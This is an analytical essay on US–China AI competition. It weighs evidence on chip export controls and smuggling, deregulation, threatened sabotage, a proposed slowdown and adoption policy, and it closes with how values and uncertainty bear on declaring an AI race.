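Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones, though estimates of the gap depend on what they include. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, including chips that China made itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates the share at about an eighth.

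Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's computing power. If the rest of that computing power is held fixed, smuggled chips could make up 18 to 55 per cent of the total. One clue is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

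*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls depend on abilities they don't provide, such as checking who uses a chip after it is sold and catching chips diverted through third countries. But smuggling on this scale also suggests that legal supplies are short.

Domestic production has not filled the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

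American controls caused only part of the shortage. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan also blames Chinese companies' much smaller access to capital. Beijing could also have relieved much of the shortage by letting in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which have almost as much processing power as all the chips smuggled through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

### Effects on firms and models

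The most careful studies of Chinese companies concern other American restrictions. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) examines the Entity List, which names organisations that American exporters can supply only with a licence. The authors compared 149 Chinese firms on the list with similar firms not on it from 2012 to 2024, and took the difference between the two groups' changes as the effect of listing. Listing cut revenue by 58 per cent, assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so they concluded that controls shrink firms but do not, on average, put them out of business.

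The finding about survival is weak. A firm needed at least three years of data after its listing to enter the sample, so one that collapsed within two years would be missing. The same requirement means that every firm in the sample joined the list by 2022, so the study is poor evidence about the chip controls that began that October. Some firms may also have moved business into new companies that were not on the list. The data would not show this and would therefore overstate the losses.

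*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a natural experiment. In 2006 the US government proposed to control 77 categories of goods with military uses, then dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. After the rule, the first group's imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by almost 90 per cent. Relative to the second group, its research spending rose by 49 per cent and its patent applications by 41 per cent. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, patent applications related to those goods more than quadrupled.

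The two groups differed because officials kept the goods that mattered most to China's army on the list, and Chinese firms may have been keener to replace those anyway. Patents also measure effort better than success. An advanced AI chip is harder to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that joining the Entity List reduced the number and quality of firms' patents, while Albertson and colleagues cite four papers in which it increased innovation. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that restrictions either increase or reduce innovation.

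The controls have also hurt American companies. Crosignani, Silva and colleagues found significant harm to the firms that make the restricted technology, including lower employment. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no substantial evidence of less innovation at 30 American and allied chip companies. Both findings can be right, since a company can lose sales without cutting its research.

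Evidence about AI models is thinner. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted forks, the copies of a public software project that developers make to change it. Around major American policy announcements, language-model projects associated with China each gained 0.143 more forks a week and those associated with the United States gained 0.012 more, a difference of about one fork per project every seven or eight weeks. After 2022, Chinese researchers also gave more attention to methods that save computing power.

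These patterns fit the idea that the controls pushed China towards open and efficient models, but the researchers present them only as associations. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first controls and gave developers everywhere a reason to work on language models. In addition, forks measure interest in a model rather than its quality.

### The missing comparison

To measure the controls' effect on Chinese AI as a whole, researchers would need to know how it would have developed if China could have bought any chip it wanted, which they cannot observe. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones. If they would have been three months behind without the controls, the controls have added three months to the American lead. But with plentiful chips, Chinese engineers might have had little reason to learn to use them efficiently. If the Chinese models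 would have been nine months behind as a result, the controls have cut the American lead by three months.

Comparing firms within China doesn't solve the problem, because the chip controls apply to the whole country. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 doesn't work well either, because Chinese companies could stockpile chips, the H800 stayed legal for a year, and chips remain useful for years after purchase. A sudden change in the rules is more promising. When the Trump administration blocked the H20, some Chinese companies had probably just received their orders while others were still waiting. With company records, a researcher could compare what the two groups built over the following year.

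What DeepSeek's success shows about the export controls depends on which chips it used. Jin and colleagues report that its V3 and R1 models relied on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The episode therefore tested a rule with a large gap in it, and doesn't show what DeepSeek could have done with more or better chips. Phenomenal World calls the success a "catch-22" for the controls, since either they worked and DeepSeek proved that it didn't need American chips, or they failed and DeepSeek got the chips illegally. This leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek used American chips that the rule allowed.

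Supporters of the controls emphasise the size of China's chip shortage. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. David Feith puts Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, and notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called the lack of advanced chips their main constraint. Critics focus on China's response. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* accepts that the controls limit China's access in the short term, but argues that they have made its push for self-sufficiency more urgent and unified.

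The two sides barely contradict each other, because one mostly describes the present and the other what may follow. Both can be tested against Epoch AI's prediction that the memory shortage will ease as Chinese production grows through 2030. If Huawei is still making about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2030, the critics' fear will look exaggerated. If it is making 20 per cent as much, the critics will have a stronger case, though they would still have to show that China would not have built the industry anyway.

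### When chip controls are good advice

Export controls on chips follow most naturally from the theory of decisive strategic advantage, but only if AGI arrives soon enough. If it arrives before 2030, the controls restrict China in the years leading up to it. If it arrives in 2040, China may have replaced American chips by then and have less reason to avoid a confrontation. The case for controls also assumes that the United States will use the extra time well.

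The other theories provide weaker support for controls. In an adoption contest, controls make American companies lose customers, and in a security dilemma, they may lead Beijing to move faster.

A government can withdraw an export ban more easily than it can persuade a rival to depend on its technology again. Trump lifted the ban on H200 chip sales to China with a social media post, but by then Beijing had decided to rely less on American chips.

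Controls on models have proved even harder to carry out than controls on chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes an order that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

### Lighter regulation

People who want to win an AI race often conclude that the government should regulate developers less. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri identifies three premises behind this advice: that a lead gained through speed will last, that regulation slows developers a lot, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the safeguards. Abiri thinks all three are false.

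Abiri disputes the first premise by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This is evidence that leads have been short, but a gap in test scores also shrinks when the tests become too easy. Abiri's evidence on the second premise comes largely from environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness. The effects of regulating a car factory are a poor guide to those of regulating an AI laboratory, so each AI rule's effect on competitiveness needs its own estimate. For example, a six-week test before release delays every model by six weeks, but the delays do not add up if the laboratory keeps working on the next model during the test.

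On the third premise, Abiri warns that deregulation would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier to carry out. This is a good reason to keep safeguards on American models, although an attacker could still use a foreign model that lacks them.

If no race exists, lighter regulation gives up safety to protect a lead that nobody was threatening. How easily a government could correct that mistake depends on the form of the policy. A one-year exemption from testing would expire on its own, but the ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 and did not enact would have been much harder to undo.

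### Threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence by threatening sabotage. This advice follows from the theory of decisive strategic advantage if a state can't expect to win the race itself and would rather nobody won. The advice also requires that a state can recognise a dangerous project in time, that sabotage would delay the project by more than a few weeks, and that the victim would not respond by going to war.

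The hardest part of attacking projects to build superintelligence may be recognising them. Suppose that 10 out of 100 large AI projects are attempts to build superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency identifies 90 per cent of those but also flags 10 per cent of the others. It would flag 9 superintelligence projects and 9 others, so if a state attacked every flagged project, half of its attacks would hit the wrong target. Rendall and colleagues describe assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often wrong, which makes such mistakes more likely. They also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already weakened it.

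If superintelligence would not bring lasting dominance, a government that attacked a data centre to prevent it would have risked war to delay an ordinary commercial product. Unlike a threat, the attack could not be taken back. The policy might still be worth having if the threat were so believable that nobody tested it, but there is no record of such threats in AI to judge by.

### Slowing down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, with support from Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

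Amodei's more detailed plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed in November. Amodei opposes a general pause and instead proposes legislation requiring the leading laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

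Unlike a test before release, this waiting period could add up. Four such models in a row would require 240 to 360 days of waiting, although laboratories could keep using their older models while they waited. The best Chinese models are only months behind, so repeated waits could use up much of the American lead if China did not adopt a similar rule. This matters much more to someone who expects the first AGI to be decisive than to someone who expects the contest to depend on adoption.

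David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Outside testing and resident evaluators would be easier for Anthropic to afford than for a small competitor. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only above a high level of computing power. Legislation also has an advantage over a voluntary agreement, which could expose companies to antitrust claims. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors.

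A slowdown that both countries joined would depend on different premises, namely that each government can control its own companies and check on the other. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reviews methods that governments could put in place within about a year to check where chips are, who is using them and what for. Avellar and Grunewald designed these for American export controls but note that the same methods could help to monitor an international agreement. Checking what chips are used for is the most relevant to a slowdown, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

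If fears about advanced AI are exaggerated, a slowdown delays medicines and economic growth for no good reason. A slowdown is easier to reverse than the other restrictive policies because laboratories can resume work, but a rival that cheated would keep its gains.

### Investment in adoption

Governments can promote adoption by training engineers, setting technical standards and helping small firms buy computing power. The adoption theory directly supports these policies, but they work only if public money changes what firms do. Some firms would have adopted AI without help, and others may have no good use for it yet. Phenomenal World reports that many new data centres in China were underused in 2025, and that Brazil's efforts to promote AI had done little for jobs or productivity. The number of firms using AI for a particular task would be a better measure of a programme than the amount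 of equipment it has bought.

The policy's main attraction is that it does limited harm if the theory is wrong, since a country can always use more engineers. A believer in decisive advantage would object that the money and chips should go into training the best model, and if AGI were close, using them elsewhere would be a serious setback. Although a government can reduce its spending each year, hospitals that have come to depend on a faulty system may find it hard to stop using it.

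### Choosing a policy when the theory is uncertain

A government that doesn't know which theory is right can ask how badly each policy might turn out compared with the alternatives. A policy's regret under a theory is the best payoff available if that theory is true, minus the policy's own payoff in that case. The table shows invented payoffs to the United States, with regrets in brackets. The payoffs are based on the assumption that coming first in an AGI race would bring a large and lasting advantage.

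| Policy | AGI race | Adoption contest | Security dilemma | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | 9 (0) | 3 (6) | 1 (8) | 8 |
| Negotiated slowdown | 5 (4) | 2 (7) | 9 (0) | 7 |
| Investment in adoption | 3 (6) | 9 (0) | 5 (4) | 6 |

Investing in adoption has the smallest maximum regret, so a cautious government would choose it. But suppose the payoff of chip controls in an AGI race were 12 instead of 9. The largest regret from investing in adoption would rise to 9, while the largest regrets from controls and from a slowdown would stay at 8 and 7. The government should then negotiate a slowdown. Oddly, a higher payoff for controls leads it to choose a slowdown, because adoption now falls further short of the best policy in an AGI race. Controls become the best choice only if their payoff in that race rises above 13.

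Regret doesn't depend on how likely each theory is, so one far-fetched theory can determine the choice. Analysts can instead multiply each payoff by their confidence in the theory and add up the results. With the earlier example's confidences of 22 per cent in the AGI race, 26 in the adoption contest and 52 in the security dilemma, a slowdown scores 6.3, adoption 5.6 and controls 3.3. With the confidences of the critic who thought that China would hide a race to AGI, about 39, 20 and 40 per cent, the slowdown still comes first at 6.0, followed by adoption at 5.0 and controls at 4.5. The critic and the first analyst disagree about how plausible the theories are, but given these payoffs they should recommend the same policy.

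The payoffs of each policy are harder to agree on than how much confidence each theory deserves, because payoffs combine predictions with judgements about how much each outcome matters. A government could also combine policies, such as by investing in AI adoption while funding better ways to track chips, which would help enforce export controls now and verify a slowdown later.

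## Judging a theory's normative implications

Policy payoffs depend partly on values, and so does the earlier decision to treat a theory as true. Nobody can prove that China is or isn't racing to AGI, so an official has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, and how good it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this is true of all science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged that the evidence is strong enough. People should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison, but they can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had been that the first atomic explosion wouldn't start an uncontrollable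 chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. Arthur Compton's limit was a chance of three in a million.

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) applies the idea to studies of whether dioxins, a group of pollutants, cause cancer in rats. A stricter test of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, while missed dangers harm public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, although a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million. An analyst of AI competition can't enlarge the sample in this way, because there are too few superpowers to study.

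Values also affect how people classify data. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven experts had to settle their disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth cancerous will miss few cancers but raise more false alarms. Analysts face a similar choice with the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request, which covers both software and airframes. If they count all of it as AI, they are less likely to overlook a build-up but more likely to report one that isn't there.

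Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should state the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, because the harm a mistake does depends on how people use the hypothesis. Someone might be sure enough that a vaccine contains no active polio virus to give it to pet monkeys, but not to children. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who states a probability of 40 per cent has accepted the claim that the probability is 40 per cent.

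Rudner is correct about that, but giving a number still leaves the reader freer to decide than announcing that there is a race. Advisers can't always give a number, though. On the British intelligence scale, "likely" starts at about 55 per cent, so an analyst who is between 50 and 60 per cent sure has to decide whether to use the word, knowing that a minister may act on it. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* defends a version of Rudner's conclusion that applies to advisers in this position.

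### A threshold for each action

A government can declare a race that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Let F be the harm an action would do if there were no race, and M the harm it would prevent if there were one. If p is the probability of a race, acting has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected harm of pM. Acting is therefore better when

p > F/(F + M)

As Jeffrey's example of the vaccine suggests, the threshold depends on the action. These numbers are invented:

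| Action | Harm if there is no race (F) | Harm prevented if there is one (M) | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more analysts who read Chinese | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Tighten security at AI laboratories | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Start a crash programme for AGI | 60 | 40 | 60% |

Someone who is 40 per cent confident that China is racing should support the extra analysts and the tighter security but not the crash programme. The thresholds also determine how strong new evidence has to be. An analyst who starts at 10 per cent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 2.25 before supporting the tighter security, and at least 13.5 before supporting the crash programme.

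Only the ratio of F to M matters, so multiplying both by a thousand leaves the threshold unchanged. This is a problem for the argument that the stakes are too high to wait for evidence. Aschenbrenner can say that missing a race would let a dictatorship dominate the world, and critics can say that a needless race could end in humanity losing control of superintelligence. Taken alone, either catastrophe would be a reason to act on less evidence to prevent it, but an analyst has to count both.

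People can also be right to act on a belief that turns out to be false. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) argues that American scientists were right to push for an atomic bomb in 1942, because they knew so little about Germany's programme. A German monopoly would have been so terrible that even a modest probability of one justified the project. Still, the response to this false alarm took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944, and Soviet spies stole the Manhattan Project's secrets, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner. After the discovery in Strasbourg, fear of a German bomb no longer justified the project.

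### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both talking about a race and actually having one. The risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, warns that the idea of a race can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Verity Harding, who leads the project behind the collection, says leaders who believe in a race with no known finish line will follow one rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*).

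For the prophecy to fulfil itself, several things have to happen in order:

1. Influential Americans say that there is a race.
2. The US government adopts policies to win it because of what they say.
3. China's government sees those policies as a threat.
4. China speeds up its AI development in response.
5. Americans take this as proof that they were right, and speed up again.

There is plenty of evidence that influential Americans talk about an AI race. The AI Now Institute describes how the race went from an occasional talking point to the basis of joint initiatives by government, the military and industry.

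It is harder to show that the talk changed policy. AI Now notes that state support for AI grew quickly as the talk spread, but officials who already wanted to support the industry may have adopted the talk because it was useful. The best evidence is still the private remarks by Biden's aides that they were trying to stop China from getting to AGI first. Talk of a race can also make some policies harder to propose. Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars.

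China's government clearly saw the chip controls as hostile. But Chinese strategists had already reacted to two White House reports in 2016, which were about preparing the United States for AI, not beating China. American officials could therefore alarm Beijing without mentioning a race.

The evidence that China sped up in response is strong for chips and weak for AGI. China has pushed harder for self-sufficiency in chips since the controls, but The Wire China reports no sign of a large state project to build AGI. American talk may also have helped Chinese leaders rally support for AI. He and Heeks cite the political scientist Jinghan Zeng's argument that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public, and describe this as partly a response to American militarisation.

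DeepSeek is a private company, so its model was not evidence that China's government had changed its plans, though Americans took DeepSeek's success in 2025 as proof of a race.

Some critics say both that China isn't racing to AGI and that talk of a race creates one. Americans have talked about an AI race since 2017, so the stronger the evidence for the first claim, the weaker the evidence for the second. Critics can still say that such talk makes a race more likely.

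That weaker claim would be false if American policy would have been the same without the talk, or if China's plans didn't respond to it. Researchers could identify months when American leaders talked much more about winning but released no important model and changed no rule. If drafts of Chinese budgets and orders to laboratories never changed after such months, but did change after new American models or export controls, the talk would have had little effect on China, except perhaps indirectly by leading to the export controls.

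If the prophecy argument is right, officials need more evidence before they declare a race. Suppose declaring one has an F of 20 and an M of 60, which gives a threshold of 25 per cent. If a false declaration also had a 10 per cent chance of starting a real race that did 100 units of harm, F would rise to 30 and the threshold to 33 per cent. If the chance were 50 per cent, the threshold would be 54 per cent. The evidence officials need therefore depends partly on how likely a false declaration is to start a real race, which nobody has measured.

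### The cost of saying nothing

Keeping quiet about a real rival is also risky. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, argues that AI will profoundly change what makes a country militarily powerful, and that much depends on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and other industries. If he is right, a government that avoided the subject for fear of provoking China could leave its army unprepared. Even in the Cambridge collection, the former Japanese foreign minister Kono Taro warns against complacency, using Japan's experience to show how middle powers can lose influence when technology changes.

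Staying silent about a race might not reassure a rival, because governments also react to what others can do. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about falling behind and about threats to the regime's ideology and security. OpenAI's product caused this anxiety without any American official having to declare a race. China's response included new rules on generative AI to protect domestic stability, so an anxious government doesn't always respond by speeding up AI development.

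Officials can tell the public true and useful things about China's military AI without declaring a race. For example, they can say that China's army wants software to find American submarines without saying that China is racing to AGI. They can also correct old alarms that proved false. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the US government kept the facts about Soviet forces secret for years after the missile gap scare, so the public couldn't tell that the alarm had been false.

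### Whose security, and whose lead

A theory about the security of states can leave out the security of people. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) points out that states that race endanger their own citizens, their rivals' citizens and people in neutral countries. Criminals have stolen and used cyberweapons that the US government developed, and dangerous germs escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. A government might accept such risks in return for a lead, but people in neutral countries would bear some of the risk without having agreed to it.

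Counting people in neutral countries can change the decision. Take the policy with an F of 20 and an M of 60 for the United States, ignoring any race it might start. Suppose it would also do 40 units of harm to neutral countries if there were no race, and prevent 10 units of harm to them if there were one. The threshold is 25 per cent if only Americans count, 80 per cent if only the neutral countries count, and 46 per cent if everyone counts equally. An American and a Brazilian who agree on all the evidence could therefore reach different decisions about whether to act.

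Aschenbrenner assumes that an American lead would be good for the rest of the free world. That may be true for Taiwan, which has good reason to fear China, but it is less clear elsewhere. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle says that the United States uses its control of key infrastructure to punish those who don't follow its interests, and cites a visa ban on the former European commissioner Thierry Breton. She also notes that China's past investments in infrastructure give it leverage over many African and central Asian economies. A country that depended on either power's AI could face similar pressure.

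Coyle argues that the idea of an arms race harms middle powers by making AI policy seem like a choice between sides. About two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods is in components, so nearly every country depends on several others for its digital infrastructure. Vietnam, for example, has a leading domestic company and does its own research on local language models, but it also has foreign partnerships.

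The claim that smaller countries will have to choose a side is a prediction, and the evidence for it is mixed. He and Heeks describe how Southeast Asian states made different choices about using equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in their 5G networks, mostly without committing to either power. South Korea's presidential adviser on AI wants to sell a "sovereign AI" to countries wary of both. Rivalry might even help smaller countries if it brings them cheaper models and better offers. But He and Heeks found little research on how poorer countries see the contest, so claims that it will help or harm them have little evidence.

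The argument can also leave out people inside China. AI Now Institute observes that Americans who cite China as a reason not to regulate tend to overlook Chinese gig workers who protest their working conditions and a lively debate in China about facial recognition.

### Harm to people of Chinese descent

In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives old fears of Asian people. Some commentators present the competition as a clash of civilisations. One writer traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and described Chinese citizens as docile. In 2023 an American general suggested that US military AI would be more ethical because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society".

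McInerney connects such language to the treatment of people in the United States. In 1982 two men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draftsman, to death, blaming him for layoffs that the public attributed to Japanese carmakers. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative to catch economic spies. MIT Technology Review found that it grew to include cases with any connection to China, and that 88 per cent of those charged were of Chinese heritage. According to He and Heeks, the investigations made some Chinese American scientists consider leaving the country or stop applying for federal grants. If many did, the programme also weakened the American research it was meant to protect.

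The article is better evidence that such language exists than that it is common, because McInerney chose relevant articles from daily news alerts rather than sampling at random. It also doesn't establish that talk of an AI race caused the China Initiative, which was about spying in general. The 88 per cent figure strongly suggests profiling, but to prove it we would need to know how many other people did similar things and were not charged.

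The moral objection doesn't depend on any of these figures. It is wrong to treat people as suspects because of their ancestry, even if China is racing to AGI. Racist language about China is also not evidence that it isn't racing.

### Who a theory is for

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Cox wrote that theory is "always for someone and for some purpose". He contrasted theories that take the existing order as given and try to make it work with theories that ask how the order came about and how it might change. Someone who takes rivalry between states as given will ask how the United States can win, and may never ask whether it has to compete in this way. Chatham House argues that the idea of a race also affects what counts as winning, because it favours a narrow, mostly Western view of progress that values sheer scale.

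Cox's dictum also applies to critics. Harding was the first global head of policy at DeepMind, and one of her complaints about the arms race idea is that it sidelines middle powers such as the United Kingdom. That complaint could be fair and also reflect a British interest.

Critics of Cox usually object that where a theory comes from doesn't determine whether it is true. They are right, but Cox's question can still show an analyst which theories have been overlooked. People who work for one of the two main powers may not think of a theory in which smaller countries matter, and so may never look for evidence for it.

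### Reporting both kinds of objection

Douglas argues in *Values in Science* that values can be a direct reason to study a question or to reject a cruel method. When scientists assess a claim, values may help them decide how much evidence is enough, but values must not count as evidence. Otherwise people could believe whatever they wanted to be true. One way to catch this mistake is to check whether someone's view changes when good new evidence arrives.

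A moral objection can require a theory to be more probable before it justifies an action, or rule the action out entirely, but it can't change how likely the theory is to be true. Analysts should therefore give the theory's probability and the evidence for it first. They should then describe separately what harm would come from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the theory, who would suffer it, and which actions would be wrong however likely the theory is.

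Suppose an analyst thinks it 20 per cent likely that China is racing to AGI, would support a crash programme at 60 per cent or more, and opposes profiling scientists of Chinese descent whatever China is doing. If satellite images and leaked orders raised their estimate to 70 per cent, the analyst should support the programme or explain which harm they had misjudged, but should still oppose the profiling.
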